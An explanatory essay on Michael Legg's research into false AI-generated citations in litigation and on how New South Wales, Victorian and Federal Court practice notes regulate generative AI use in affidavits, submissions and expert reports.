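# Michael Legg on Australian court practice notes about generative AI

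## Michael Legg and the problem of false citations in court

Michael Legg is a professor of law at UNSW Sydney who specialises in civil procedure, class actions and innovation in the legal profession. He directs the Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession (the Centre), which UNSW's law faculty launched in late 2023. Since early 2024, Legg and his colleagues have written about people who use generative AI in court cases and then give judges legal authorities that do not exist. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text or other content in response to a prompt.

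Australian courts have responded partly through practice notes, which are published instructions on how to prepare and run cases. The New South Wales Supreme Court's practice note on generative AI, SC Gen 23, has been in force since 3 February 2025. It forbids using generative AI to write the content of an affidavit, which is a witness's sworn or affirmed written evidence. It allows generative AI for an expert report, a specialist's written opinion given as evidence, only with the court's permission, known as leave. The Victorian courts' guidelines instead encourage people to disclose to the court whether or how they used generative AI. The choice between restriction and disclosure is the main policy question on which Legg and the Centre have commented.

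### How a false case reaches a judge

Australian courts decide disputes partly by following earlier decisions, so written arguments cite those decisions as authority. Generative AI can hallucinate, which means it produces false output that looks real, such as a citation to a case that does not exist. In *AI is creating fake legal cases*, Legg and Vicki McNamara (2024) attribute this to a model filling gaps where its training data is inadequate or flawed. A year earlier, Legg gave a more basic explanation, that language software calculates the probability of words appearing next to one another. This better explains why the fakes are so convincing. A case citation has a fixed form (party names, year, court, number), and software that produces likely sequences of words can reproduce that form even when no such case exists.

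The best-known example is *Mata v Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York. The lawyers researched a brief with ChatGPT, did not know that it could hallucinate, and never checked that the cases existed. The court dismissed their client's case and fined them and their firm. Legg and McNamara also describe how Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, gave his own lawyer cases that Google's chatbot had made up. Cohen assumed that his lawyer would check them, but the lawyer put them in a court filing unchecked.

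Self-represented litigants, who conduct their cases without a lawyer, also file false citations. They can get an official-looking legal argument from a chatbot for free, and may have no legal training to help them judge it.

### What Legg has written, and with whom

Legg was writing about AI and lawyers well before ChatGPT. He wrote the book *Artificial Intelligence and the Legal Profession* (2020) with Felicity Bell, now the Centre's deputy director. Doug Jones (2024), in *Some Thoughts on Artificial Intelligence*, called it the most comprehensive and useful guide for legal audiences. Legg also led the team that produced a guide to AI for judges and tribunal members, according to UNSW's *AI Insider*.

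Legg's main writings on false citations begin with the March 2024 article he wrote with McNamara, a senior research associate at the Centre, which first appeared on the news and commentary site The Conversation. They thought guidance from professional bodies helped but wanted something mandatory, and they urged Australian courts to adopt practice notes or rules. In June 2024 they published "Generative AI, Fake Law and Professional Guidance" in the *Australian Law Journal*, which UNSW's *Technology and the Law* (2024) describes as addressing the rise of fake and inaccurate citations. "Fake it 'til you Make it", which Legg wrote alone and published in the same journal that September, sets out his argument about lawyers' duties.

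On 29 September 2025, Legg published another article in The Conversation, about people who use AI in place of a lawyer. It was republished as *Australians are using AI in their court cases*. He is the sole named author, though he thanks Selena Shannon of the Centre for contributing. He concludes that people are turning to AI to solve an access to justice problem, but that it is not yet well suited to the task.

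The last of the five is Legg, McNamara and Armin Alimardani's *The Promise and the Peril of the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Litigation*, published in the *UNSW Law Journal* in December 2025. The three ask why people fail to check AI output. They attribute this partly to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated process more than it deserves, and to "verification drift", in which a user who meant to check gradually stops seeing the need. They then consider education, certification, sanctions and prohibition as remedies.

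The Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's November 2025 review of court cases, *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025) (the Centre's report), lists Legg as director but names no individual authors. His role as director does not by itself make either this report or the Centre's March 2026 guide to court and regulator rules, *GenAI use in litigation*, his own work.

It is unclear whether Legg helped write the submission that researchers from the Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession (2025) and UNSW's law faculty made to the Victorian Law Reform Commission. The researchers do not name themselves in its text, and they say they are giving their own views, not an institutional position. They also say that three of them co-wrote the guide for judges, whose five authors were Bell, Lyria Bennett Moses, Legg, J Silove and M Zalnieriute. Legg may be one of the three, but nothing confirms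 it, so it is safer to attribute the submission to the researchers as a group.

### The argument from lawyers' existing duties

In "Fake it 'til you Make it", Legg starts from two dangers: "fake law", which comes from hallucination, and "fake evidence", which malevolent people create deliberately. In the abstract, published in Thomson Reuters' *Australian Law Journal update* (2024), he argues that lawyers already owe duties that protect the courts against such harms. He names the duties to the court and the administration of justice, and those of independence, competence and supervision. If lawyers comply, judges are less likely to be misled, parties less likely to suffer unfairness, and the public less likely to lose confidence in the system. He sees this reliance on lawyers as continuing a long collaboration between judges and the profession.

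The most directly applicable duty is the duty to the court, which requires lawyers not to mislead it. The Centre's report, which refers readers to Legg's article on the point, treats presenting fake law and unverified AI output as misleading the court. Lawyers can breach this duty without acting in bad faith. In *Valu*, a 2025 migration case, Judge Skaros described a lawyer's duty to ensure that the court is not misled "even if unintentionally".

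Legg discussed competence, independence and supervision in *Lawyers' Ethics and the use of Artificial intelligence*, an April 2023 article for *Brief*, a magazine of the Law Society of Western Australia. He bases the duty of competence on rule 4 of the Australian Solicitors' Conduct Rules, which requires solicitors to deliver legal services competently, diligently and promptly. An official comment on the American model rules expressly mentions technology. Australian solicitors had no equivalent, but Legg argues that the general rule covers technology anyway, because nobody can now represent a client competently without it. A lawyer who searches only the books in the office, for example, cannot match one who knows how to search an online database. He says competence means being able to choose a suitable tool, use it correctly, understand its risks and challenge what it produces. On that reading,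 a solicitor who files a chatbot's research without knowing that chatbots hallucinate has a competence problem even if the citations turn out to be correct.

Lawyers usually think of professional independence as resistance to pressure from clients, employers or their own commercial interests. Legg extends it to software, because a lawyer who lets a program choose the precedents or predict the result has arguably stopped exercising professional judgment.

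The hardest problem Legg raises is that lawyers may not be able to follow the common suggestion to supervise AI as they would a junior colleague. They may lack the technical knowledge to assess how the software works, and even its developers may not fully understand how it reached an answer. Legg's solution is for lawyers to supervise the output instead of the software. For generative AI, this means verifying the output against authoritative sources, such as the published judgment.

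I think this step makes the argument workable, because lawyers can look up a case without knowing how to explain a neural network.

 

In *JNE24*, another 2025 migration case, Judge Gerrard said that, as well as checking that a cited case is real, the lawyer must read it, confirm that it supports the point and make sure that no higher court has since overturned it. The Centre's submission warns that extensive checking may reduce or cancel the efficiency gains that made AI attractive.

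The same duties can also give lawyers reason to use AI. Legg points to technology-assisted review, in which software trained by a lawyer sorts large sets of documents for relevance. Studies have found it cheaper and more accurate than human review in large cases, so a lawyer who bills for manual review may be overcharging. Existing duties therefore give little support to a general ban on AI.

The weak point of relying on lawyers' existing duties is that these duties already bound the lawyers who filed false citations. In the Centre's submission, the researchers answer that the obligations are adequate but that lawyers need to better understand how they apply to AI, and so need continuing education.

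### Dayal: the duties applied

An Australian case from August 2024 illustrates these duties. A solicitor in a family law matter in Victoria used an AI research tool in LEAP, software for law firms, to generate a list of authorities with summaries. He gave the list to the Federal Circuit and Family Court without checking it, and the authorities were fictitious. According to the Centre's report, he admitted that he had not understood how the tool worked and accepted that accuracy was his responsibility. He also apologised, compensated the other side for its costs and notified his insurer.

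Judge Humphreys nonetheless referred him to the Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner, which regulates lawyers in the state. The judge said that the referral was not a punishment, and that it was in the public interest for the regulator to know about the conduct, given how many lawyers were starting to use AI in litigation. The published judgment, *Dayal*, does not name the solicitor or his firm. Humphreys relied on the paramount duty to the court, the duty of competence and diligence, and the duty not to bring the profession into disrepute, all of which are older than generative AI.

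The regulator responded much more severely than the judge. In a statement of September 2025, it explained that it had varied the solicitor's practising certificate. He may no longer run his own practice or handle trust money (money that a lawyer holds for others), and he must work as an employee under supervision for two years. *Dayal* supports Legg's claim that the existing duties reach false AI output. It is weaker evidence that they prevent it from reaching a judge, since they were enforced only after the judge had received the list. The error came from a tool in professional legal software, which a lawyer might reasonably expect to be more reliable than a public chatbot.

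### What the Centre counted

*Dayal* is one of 520 cases in the dataset behind the Centre's report. The Centre searched official records from Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, New Zealand, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The cases date from 1 January 2023 to 30 September 2025. The Centre included a case if a court, tribunal or similar body recorded that a party had used, or had probably used, generative AI to prepare material for the proceedings. It left out cases known only from media reports or anecdotes.

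The United States supplied 319 of the cases and Australia 87, ahead of Canada with 57 and the United Kingdom with 31. About three-quarters of the total came from the first nine months of 2025. The split between lawyers and other users is more important for policy:

| Who used generative AI | Australia | All ten jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented litigants | 68 | 351 |
| Legal professionals | 10 | 139 |
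| Others | 9 | 30 |
| Total | 87 | 520 |

Self-represented litigants account for 78% of the Australian cases, which limits how far Legg's 2024 argument applies, because rules of professional conduct bind only lawyers. These litigants must still follow the court's practice notes and not mislead the court, but they have no practising certificate to lose and often have no way to check a citation properly. The Centre thinks most of their misuse of generative AI is inadvertent.

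False citations are also only part of the trouble. The Centre found four recurring problems, a classification it took from the article by Legg, McNamara and Alimardani:

- fake or incorrect citations and summaries of cases;
- flawed legal reasoning, with irrelevant or mistaken arguments;
- incorrect documents, with procedural defects and other substantive errors;
- overlong documents, and the "flooding" of courts and opponents with them.

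All four problems existed before ChatGPT, and generative AI appears to make them worse. The Centre says failure to verify is a key cause of false citations and flawed reasoning, but less so of defective or excessive documents. A litigant could check every citation in a 200-page submission and still give the other side too much to read.

The dataset cannot show how common AI use is in litigation. Use that causes no trouble may never appear in a judgment, so the sample overrepresents uses that went wrong. Other cases are missing because nobody noticed the AI, because someone corrected the error before the hearing, or because the court never published its decision. The Centre's report describes its figures as likely the "tip of the iceberg". Comparisons between countries are also unreliable, because Americans can read many court filings online, while Australian filings are often closed to the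 public and many courts publish only selected decisions.

The figures also can't show whether court guidance reduces misuse. Australian cases rose sharply in 2025, as more courts were issuing rules. That could mean that the rules were failing, that more people were using AI, or that the rules had prompted judges to mention AI when they saw it. The Centre treats this as an open question. Misuse has not stopped. In September 2026, Lawyers Weekly reported that a court had ordered a migration lawyer to pay about $9,000 personally over "unacceptable" use of AI.

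## New South Wales: restrictions on affidavits and expert reports

The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Supreme Court Practice Note SC Gen 23* (2025) sets different rules for arguments and evidence. A barrister may draft written submissions with ChatGPT if somebody checks the references properly, but a witness may not use it to write an affidavit. The practice note applies to lawyers and self-represented litigants, and lawyers must draw it to the attention of any expert they instruct.

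SC Gen 23 covers software that generates substantive content, so it excludes tools that only correct spelling, transcribe, translate or format. It also excludes ordinary search engines, and legal research software that uses AI to search legislation, judgments and commentary. The exception for research software may be hard to apply, because the note lists Lexis Advance AI and Westlaw Precision, both legal research products, as examples of generative AI. Presumably the note doesn't apply when a lawyer uses such a product to find a judgment, but does apply when the lawyer asks it to write an answer.

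### What the note requires

Paragraph 9A restricts entering certain material into a generative AI program: subpoenaed documents, information under a suppression or non-publication order, and material that legislation forbids anyone to publish. It also covers information under the *Harman* undertaking, an implied promise by a party who obtains documents through compulsion in a case to use them only for that case. The lawyer or other person running the case may enter this material only if satisfied that it will stay within a controlled environment, that confidentiality restrictions bind the supplier, and that the material will be used only for that case and not to train any AI model.

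Subject to those limits, paragraph 9B allows people to use generative AI to prepare material including chronologies, indexes, witness lists, briefs, draft prosecution case statements, summaries of documents and transcripts, and written submissions.

Paragraph 10 forbids using generative AI to generate the content of affidavits, witness statements, character references and other material for use in evidence or cross-examination. Paragraph 12 also forbids using it to embellish, strengthen, dilute or otherwise rephrase a witness's written evidence. Under paragraph 13, an affidavit, witness statement or character reference must contain a statement that generative AI did not generate its content. In exceptional cases, the court may give leave to use generative AI for an attachment.

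The note requires anyone who used generative AI to prepare written submissions to confirm in the document itself that every legal citation and reference to the evidence exists, is accurate and is relevant (paragraph 16). They may not rely solely on generative AI for this check (paragraph 17). Because only people who used generative AI must include the confirmation, it also reveals that they used it.

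An expert needs the court's leave before using generative AI to draft any part of a report (paragraph 20). The application must identify the program, the proposed use, its benefit and any documents that the expert wants to submit to the program (paragraph 21). An expert who gets leave must then disclose which parts of the report involved AI and attach a record of how they used it, including any prompts, unless the court waives the record (paragraph 22). Paragraph 23 sets a separate procedure for certain reports in professional negligence and work injury cases. Under this procedure, a party who wants to rely on a report prepared with AI must ask for leave at the first directions hearing, where a judge organises the case.

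The note both restricts AI use and requires disclosure. Witnesses must state that they did not use AI, and experts who have leave to use it must explain how they used it. Williams, Roe and colleagues at the law firm Clayton Utz compare six disclosure regimes in *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model?* (2026) and call this one the most prescriptive.

Chief Justice Andrew Bell issued separate guidelines for judges together with the original practice note. The guidelines allow a judge to ask any litigant whether they used generative AI in a document and how they checked it. They also list warning signs of AI use, such as repetitive language and spelling more common in other countries.

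### What changed before the note took effect

The court first issued SC Gen 23 on 21 November 2024, then replaced it on 28 January 2025, six days before it took effect. The District Court of New South Wales' *District Court General Practice Note 2* (2024), which adopted the note for that court, includes the November text. The main differences are:

| Subject | November 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
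| Confidential and compulsorily produced material | Paragraph 9: nobody may enter it into any generative AI program | Paragraph 9A: people may enter it if satisfied that the safeguards apply |
| Permitted tasks | No list | Paragraph 9B: a list, including summaries and written submissions |
| Affidavits and other evidence | Paragraph 10: no generative AI for content | The same ban, but it does not cover merely preparatory work |
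| Checking citations | Paragraph 17: no generative AI | Generative AI may help but cannot be the only check |

The requirements in paragraphs 13, 16 and 20 to 23 stayed the same. The Supreme Court of New South Wales called the amendments minor when it announced the new version in *AI Practice Note* (2025). That understates the change to paragraph 9, which replaced a complete ban with conditional permission.

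Four days before the reissue, the Centre's researchers wrote that paragraph 9 "may come to be amended". They noted that lawyers already used e-discovery software to search and sort large collections of compulsorily produced documents. This software has security measures to stop confidential information from reaching outside AI programs, the harm the court wanted to prevent. Many e-discovery suppliers, they added, were testing generative AI or adding it to their products. Read literally, the November text would have barred lawyers from using those features on some of the documents they most needed to sort.

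Paragraph 9A deals with the same problem, but there is no evidence that the submission caused the change. The researchers wrote to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, not the New South Wales court. The court said that Bell had foreshadowed amendments at a December briefing, and that the change to paragraph 9 addressed issues people had raised with him in writing and at the briefing.

### Bell's reasons for restriction

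In August 2025, Bell defended the note before the Australian Bar Association in *Change at the Bar and the Great Challenge of Gen AI*. He said New South Wales had been more cautious than any other Australian jurisdiction and most, if not all, of the world, and that he was "unapologetic" about it. His concerns included hallucinations, bias, training data that might be out of date or irrelevant to Australia, and breaches of confidentiality and copyright.

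He was also worried about unequal access. Legal publishers and large firms were building AI systems on more reliable data, but those systems were expensive, and most people would have to use public ones. Busy judges in tribunals and lower courts, which see more self-represented litigants, would then have to check material that the litigants could not.

Bell also described an experiment by a colleague, who asked ChatGPT how people perceived Bell as a judge. It called him conservative and, when asked for a source, quoted an article in the *Australian Financial Review*. When the colleague asked which article, it replied that it had not found one. Bell objected to the first answer's confidence as well as its falsity.

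In his October 2025 *Remarks on the launch of The Cambridge Handbook of Generative AI*, he said he wanted to "hasten slowly" because so much about the technology remained unresolved. He warned that those speaking for AI products are often the companies that profit from them. He also cited a 2024 Stanford study that found hallucination rates of 69% to 88% on specific legal queries. The study tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, all of which had successors by the time he spoke, so it is poor evidence about the tools lawyers were then using. The court cases he collected are better evidence because they show what litigants were filing in 2025.

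Bell follows academic work on the subject, including Legg's. In the August speech, he called the article by Legg, McNamara and Alimardani "an excellent overview of the issues".

### Whether accuracy requires a ban

In the Centre's submission, the researchers think the concern is that the material covered by paragraphs 10, 17 and 20 must be true or correct, and that generative AI may not make it so. They say it is "unclear" whether only a ban can achieve this, and suggest that the professional obligations of lawyers and experts, together with offences such as perjury, may be enough. They contrast the note with the Victorian guidelines, which advise caution.

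This is a cautious argument, not a claim that the restrictions are wrong. It addresses the November text, including the absolute version of paragraph 17, and works better for some documents than for others.

#### A witness's own words

The researchers' premise is too narrow for affidavits. Bell thinks it should be uncontroversial that an affidavit "should contain and reflect a person's own knowledge", which is a different requirement from accuracy. Suppose a witness remembers that a car was going "pretty fast", and a chatbot changes this to "well above the speed limit". The witness might think the new version sounds right and honestly swear to it. Even if it is true, the judge no longer knows what the witness remembered, and the other side's barrister has to cross-examine the witness about words the witness did not choose.

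Perjury law would not cover this, because a person commits perjury only by swearing to something they know is false or do not believe is true. Lawyers' duties are more useful, since a lawyer must not improperly reformulate a witness's evidence, whether or not they use AI. But Bell acknowledges the criticism that lawyers are often heavily involved in shaping affidavits, so the existing rules have not ended the practice. Professional duties also do not bind a self-represented litigant who asks a chatbot to write the whole document.

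The ban is therefore easiest to defend here. Paragraph 13 also makes perjury law easier to apply, because a witness may honestly be unsure whether a chatbot's wording is accurate but will usually know whether they used one. A witness who did must either leave out the required statement or swear falsely.

Bell accepts that a lawyer may faithfully take down a witness's account and draft an affidavit from it. A drawback of paragraph 10 is that it forbids using generative AI to do the same from a recorded interview, even though the program might not change the meaning. The lawyer may use AI to transcribe the interview and for preparatory work, but not to write the affidavit's content, and the note does not define where preparation ends.

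The ban also adds little protection against deliberate fraud, because someone willing to give a court a forged document is unlikely to obey a practice note. The researchers mention *DPP v Khim*, a 2024 Victorian case in which a defendant used AI to prepare a false employment reference for a bail application.

#### An expert's reasoning

Bell makes experts attach a record of their AI use because an expert must set out the steps leading to an opinion, so that the court can examine and the other side can challenge them. An expert who adopts an AI program's conclusion may be unable to explain how the program reached it.

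The law already requires experts to show their reasoning, a point for which Bell relies on *Makita v Sprowles*, a 2001 decision about expert evidence. A judge can therefore reject an unexplained opinion without any rule about AI, which supports the researchers' position. Paragraphs 20 to 22 add earlier notice and a record of what the expert asked the program to do, which the other side can use in cross-examination.

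The American case *Kohls v Ellison* tests the suggestion that professional obligations and perjury law may be enough. The plaintiffs challenged a Minnesota law against using deepfakes to influence elections. The state's attorney general relied on a written declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communication professor and expert on AI and misinformation. The declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

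According to the law firm Dechert's summary (2024), Hancock explained that he had asked GPT-4o to draft paragraphs from his bullet points. He had typed "[cite]" in places as a reminder to himself, and the program generated citations. In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded the declaration in *Kohls v. Ellison* and refused the attorney general leave to file an amended version. According to Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* (2025), she wrote that the fake sources had destroyed Hancock's credibility with the court.

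Hancock had a professional reputation to protect in this field, and experts sign such declarations in American federal courts under penalty of perjury. Neither prevented the false citations. Hancock said he did not know about them, which would make perjury law irrelevant. The judge could exclude the evidence, but only after the plaintiffs had gone to the trouble of objecting to it.

SC Gen 23 may not have prevented the mistake. Hancock would have needed leave, and a record of his prompts might have alerted a careful reader to the placeholders. But while paragraph 16 requires people who write submissions to verify references, paragraphs 20 to 22 do not expressly require this of an expert with leave, so an expert could follow the leave procedure and still cite a study that does not exist. *Kohls* is therefore better support for mandatory verification than for mandatory leave, and Provinzino's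 own advice was to "verify AI-generated content in legal submissions!"

When Bell spoke, the judges who manage the court's lists had told him that nobody had applied for leave in the note's first seven months. Experts may have been avoiding generative AI, using it without leave, or deciding that an application was not worth the effort.

#### A citation check

Bell defended paragraph 17 with two examples of people asking one AI system to check another's output, or to confirm a doubtful case. In *LJY*, a 2025 case in a Queensland tribunal, a self-represented occupational therapist relied on a nonexistent decision, *Crime and Misconduct Commission v Chapman*. The tribunal's deputy president, Judge Dann, could not find it and asked ChatGPT, which generated directions for finding it and a description of a dispute over a solicitor's suspension.

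The other example is *JNE24*, the migration case in which Judge Gerrard explained what a proper check involves. The lawyer had researched the law with Claude, then used Microsoft Copilot to validate his submissions. He later admitted he had wrongly assumed that AI-generated content was inherently reliable.

The researchers' argument is weakest here. The *JNE24* lawyer already had a duty to check his citations and thought he was doing so. He needed to know that a second chatbot was not an adequate check, and paragraph 17 states this directly. Since the court added "solely" in January 2025, lawyers have been able to use AI as an extra check, which brings the rule much closer to what the researchers seemed to prefer. Looking up a judgment in a public database such as AustLII is a small burden. Bell has said only that he would keep the rule "at least at this point in time".

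### AI in the Court of Appeal: *May v Costaras*

Bell encountered a litigant's use of AI in *May v Costaras* (2025), a New South Wales Court of Appeal case about an investment property that a former couple had owned together. Costaras, who was defending the appeal without a lawyer, read out her arguments at the hearing in July 2025. Bell asked whether she was using a script or slides prepared by artificial intelligence, and she said she had help from AI.

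Some of her arguments were unintelligible, and others had nothing to do with the appeal. They referred to injunctions against breach of confidence and to a 1905 English case that Bell called "wholly inapposite". Her list of authorities included *Tate v Ragg*, a non-existent case with another case's citation. Bell nonetheless described her as "admirably candid" about her use of AI, as Legg reported the following month, and accepted that she was doing her best to defend her interests.

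The court dismissed the appeal and ordered the appellant to pay Costaras's costs. Bell, with whom the other two judges agreed, also adopted a passage from *Ayinde*, an English decision of the same year. In it, Dame Victoria Sharp said that freely available tools such as ChatGPT "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research" and that lawyers who use them must check the results against authoritative sources. The extract from Bell's reasons published in the legal journal Hearsay includes Sharp's acknowledgement that AI will probably keep an important role in litigation.

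The professional duty in that passage did not apply to Costaras. Paragraph 16 of SC Gen 23 applies to self-represented litigants, but only to their written arguments, so a script read aloud may fall outside it. The paragraph also requires the author to confirm that each authority is relevant. Costaras could have looked up *Tate v Ragg* and found that it did not exist, but she would have needed legal knowledge to recognise that a real case about property law was irrelevant to her own.

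### The review of the note

Paragraph 26 provides for periodic reviews because generative AI is developing quickly. Bell began one on 17 November 2025 with a short statement, *Use of Generative AI* (2025), and gave the profession until 18 December to make submissions. He listed the Centre's report and three of his own speeches among the past year's writing on the subject. He gave the report's title as "Generative AI, Future Law and Fallout", but it is "GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout". He did not endorse the report's findings or indicate which paragraphs of the practice note he might change.

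Meanwhile, the Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* applied SC Gen 23 to all of that court's proceedings from 12 January 2026. Like the District Court, the Local Court adopted the note together with any later amendments, so changes from the review will apply there automatically. The state's Land and Environment Court, Industrial Relations Commission, Personal Injury Commission and Civil and Administrative Tribunal have also adopted it, according to the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of court guidance.

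That list, current at 9 June 2026, describes SC Gen 23 as "currently under review". The court appears not to have revised the note by 8 September, when Williams and colleagues were still describing the January 2025 rules. It is unclear whether Legg or the Centre made a submission to the review.

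## Victoria and the Federal Court: permitted use with conditions

Six months before New South Wales issued SC Gen 23, the Supreme Court of Victoria published guidelines that allowed people to use generative AI for any court document. The court replaced them with a practice note on 14 May 2026, four weeks after the Federal Court issued its own. Neither court bans generative AI for affidavits or requires experts to seek leave to use it. Both hold people responsible for what they file, but they differ on when people must disclose that they used AI.

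### Victoria's 2024 guidelines

In its May 2024 guidelines, the Supreme Court of Victoria (2024) encouraged lawyers to use technology-assisted review for large sets of documents. It thought specialised legal tools were more likely to be reliable than general-purpose ones. It also warned that generative AI is not a legal research tool and that its output is "not the product of reasoning". The County Court adopted the guidelines in July 2024.

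The court called for "particular caution" with evidence. A witness could use generative AI to help prepare an affidavit but had to make sure the final version reflected the witness's "own knowledge and words". Bell later based his ban on much the same idea of what an affidavit should be, but the two courts disagreed on whether a witness could safely use AI to write one.

Disclosure was voluntary, according to *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI*, a chapter of the Victorian Law Reform Commission's report on AI in the state's courts. The court encouraged parties to tell it and each other about their AI use where appropriate, and encouraged self-represented litigants and witnesses to include a statement about the tool they had used. The Commission also found that few lawyers knew the court's guidelines well. In a 2025 survey by the state's legal regulator, only 29.1% of Victorian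 lawyers had read them.

A 2025 criminal case, *DPP v GR*, shows that guidance does little to prevent errors if lawyers don't read it. A defence lawyer used AI to help prepare joint submissions, which the prosecution agreed to before the lawyer filed them. They contained non-existent cases and fictitious quotes. Justice Elliott let the lawyer revise them, but the new version cited legislation that did not exist. Elliott said it was essential that all litigants and practitioners follow the court's guidelines.

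### What the Law Reform Commission recommended

The Commission's report, finished in October 2025, reached the Victorian parliament in February 2026. The Commission wanted to keep the permissive approach but make it more specific. It recommended that all of Victoria's courts, and its civil and administrative tribunal (VCAT), adopt an updated version of the Supreme Court's guidelines. Under the new version, people could use generative AI for submissions, but they should edit and fact-check the result, verify references against reliable sources, and not leave the checking to generative AI.

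The Federal Circuit and Family Court gave the Commission an example of why courts might want to permit AI. A self-represented litigant with limited reading and writing skills had several chances to redraft his statement of claim, the document that sets out a party's case, but could not. He then used ChatGPT to produce a readable version and told the court he had done so. Without that version, the court might have struck out his claim.

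The Commission decided against a general duty to disclose AI use. VCAT and the Victorian Bar favoured mandatory disclosure for submissions, as did 68% of lawyers in the regulator's survey. The Supreme Court's representatives called disclosure "unnecessary", because what matters is whether submissions are helpful and accurate. The Commission agreed, and expected a blanket duty to become a box-ticking exercise. It preferred to remind people that a judge could ask how they had used AI.

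The Commission cited the Centre's submission (Submission 22) several times and used two of its points in rejecting mandatory disclosure. The researchers had written that people may accidentally fail to disclose AI because they don't know a program includes it, and that a blanket requirement could add to the courts' administrative burden "without a corresponding benefit".

The Commission separately cited "Generative AI and Affidavits", a 2025 article Legg published under his own name in the *Australian Law Journal*. Several people had told the Commission that the problem with affidavits was not new, because lawyers already draft them in words their clients would not use. In response, the Commission noted Legg's argument that lawyers differ from generative AI because they owe duties of candour and honesty. It also quoted his warning that suggested wording "may infect recollection". Legg accepts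 that witnesses sometimes defer to their lawyers too, so his distinction depends mainly on the lawyers' duties.

The Commission did not recommend a ban. For affidavits, it kept the 2024 approach, which calls for caution and for the affidavit to be in the witness's own words. Character references and some other statements are not sworn, so it recommended that the people who write them verify that the contents are accurate and represent their views, whether or not they used AI. They would not have to disclose whether they had used it.

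The Commission did support disclosure by experts. Since June 2025, the Supreme Court had required experts in criminal trials to disclose any AI that helped generate or express their opinion, and to identify possible biases in its output. The Commission recommended the same for civil trials, but noted that the word "expression" might cover spelling and formatting tools, which there is no need to disclose.

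### What Victoria changed in 2026

The new practice note, SC Gen 25, no longer encourages people to volunteer that they used AI (Supreme Court of Victoria, 2026). A judge may still direct someone to provide more information about a document they produced with AI. People who use AI must be prepared to identify the parts it produced and explain how they verified them. They must also take care not to mislead anyone about the nature of their work, which might sometimes mean mentioning AI without being asked. The 2024 guidelines encouraged disclosure, which was one of the main differences between Victoria and New South Wales, so comparisons that rely on those guidelines are now out of date.

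The rule about a witness's own words remains but is now stricter. The 2024 version said that the witness "should" ensure that an affidavit met this standard. Now the relevant "Court user", which the court defines to include lawyers, must do so.

The court also said that people should verify that every case, statute, textbook or article exists and supports the point it is cited for, using a source known to be accurate. They cannot use one AI tool to check another's output, but they can read an original judgment stored inside an AI product. This exception is sensible because legal publishers now put chatbots and authentic judgments in the same software. The instruction to check articles also applies to expert reports, so it would have covered the false academic citations in *Kohls v Ellison*.

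To protect confidentiality, the court distinguishes public tools, which are openly accessible, from closed tools, which keep information in a controlled environment. People should not enter confidential or sensitive information into a public tool. Before entering it into a closed tool, they need to check the contract or privacy settings.

*Supreme Court of Victoria issues AI guidelines for court users* (2026), by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, describes the practice note as a strong endorsement of the Commission's report. It points out that the court may consider a failure to comply with a practice note when it manages a case or awards costs. It also treats the "own knowledge and words" rule as implementing the Commission's recommendation on witness statements, although the 2024 guidelines had almost the same wording. But the court did not adopt all of the Commission's recommendations. SC Gen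 25 does not require the author of an unsworn character reference to add a verification statement. The code of conduct for experts in civil trials had also not been amended as of May 2026, so the express duty to disclose AI still applied only to experts in criminal trials.

Victoria's County Court has since issued a similar practice note, according to Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI* (2026), and VCAT has also issued one.

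### How the Federal Court reached its practice note

The Federal Court began with a short statement by Chief Justice Debra Mortimer on 28 March 2025. She expected lawyers and self-represented litigants to use generative AI responsibly and consistently with their existing obligations, and to disclose that use if a judge or registrar required it, according to the *Guide to the court protocols on AI in Australian courts* (2026) by Smokeball, a legal software company.

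On 29 April, Mortimer told the profession that the court was considering either guidelines or a practice note, and invited submissions until 13 June. The Victorian Law Reform Commission recorded wide disagreement among the replies. The Law Society of South Australia wanted mandatory disclosure and restrictions like those in New South Wales, while the Law Society of Western Australia opposed both. The Law Council of Australia, which represents 16 law societies and bar associations, received such mixed views from them that it took no settled position on what the guidelines or practice note should contain.

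The court also consulted litigants and other courts, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court says it may compel disclosure of genAI use*. The court published the final practice note, GPN-AI, on 16 April 2026. Mortimer went further than her 2025 statement by requiring disclosure for some evidence even when no judge has asked for it, but she did not adopt the South Australian proposal for restrictions.

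### What the Federal Court requires

The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) applies to everyone who appears before the court or files documents with it, including witnesses and people who produce documents under a subpoena. Anyone who uses generative AI should have a basic understanding of its capabilities and risks.

The court expects the person responsible for a document prepared with generative AI to have checked it. In submissions, the cases must exist and support the argument, and the evidence must exist and be reasonably likely to be admissible. In pleadings, which set out each side's claims and defences, parties must allege only facts they reasonably think they can prove. Chronologies must be accurate. Unlike in New South Wales, nobody has to certify these checks in the document, so a judge reading properly checked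 submissions may never learn that they were prepared with AI.

The Federal Court warns that generative AI may confirm that information is accurate when it is not. Unlike Victoria, it does not expressly forbid using one AI tool to check another. A lawyer who did so and filed a false citation would still fail to meet the court's expectations.

An affidavit must reflect the witness's own recollection, knowledge or experience. An expert report should contain the expert's own opinion and reasoning. The court lets witnesses and experts use generative AI within those limits, and experts do not need leave. They must disclose it if they used it:

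- to summarise or analyse information that a witness relies on to state a fact or express an opinion;
- to create images, recordings or other multimedia for the court, which the court expects only in "highly special circumstances";
- in any other way that might reasonably be expected to affect whether the evidence is admissible or how the court uses it.

An engineer who bases an opinion on a program's summary of 400 inspection reports must therefore disclose that use, but probably need not disclose using the program to tidy up headings. The disclosure goes at the start of the document and explains as concisely as possible where and how the person used AI. The court can also order disclosure in other circumstances, including for submissions, and it expects everyone to be able to explain which tool they used, how and why. According to Mortimer, these rules are meant to help avoid misleading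 the court and other parties about how someone prepared the evidence, and to provide information for future reviews of the practice note.

The third category will be the hardest to apply because a self-represented litigant has to predict what might affect admissibility, a question lawyers argue about.

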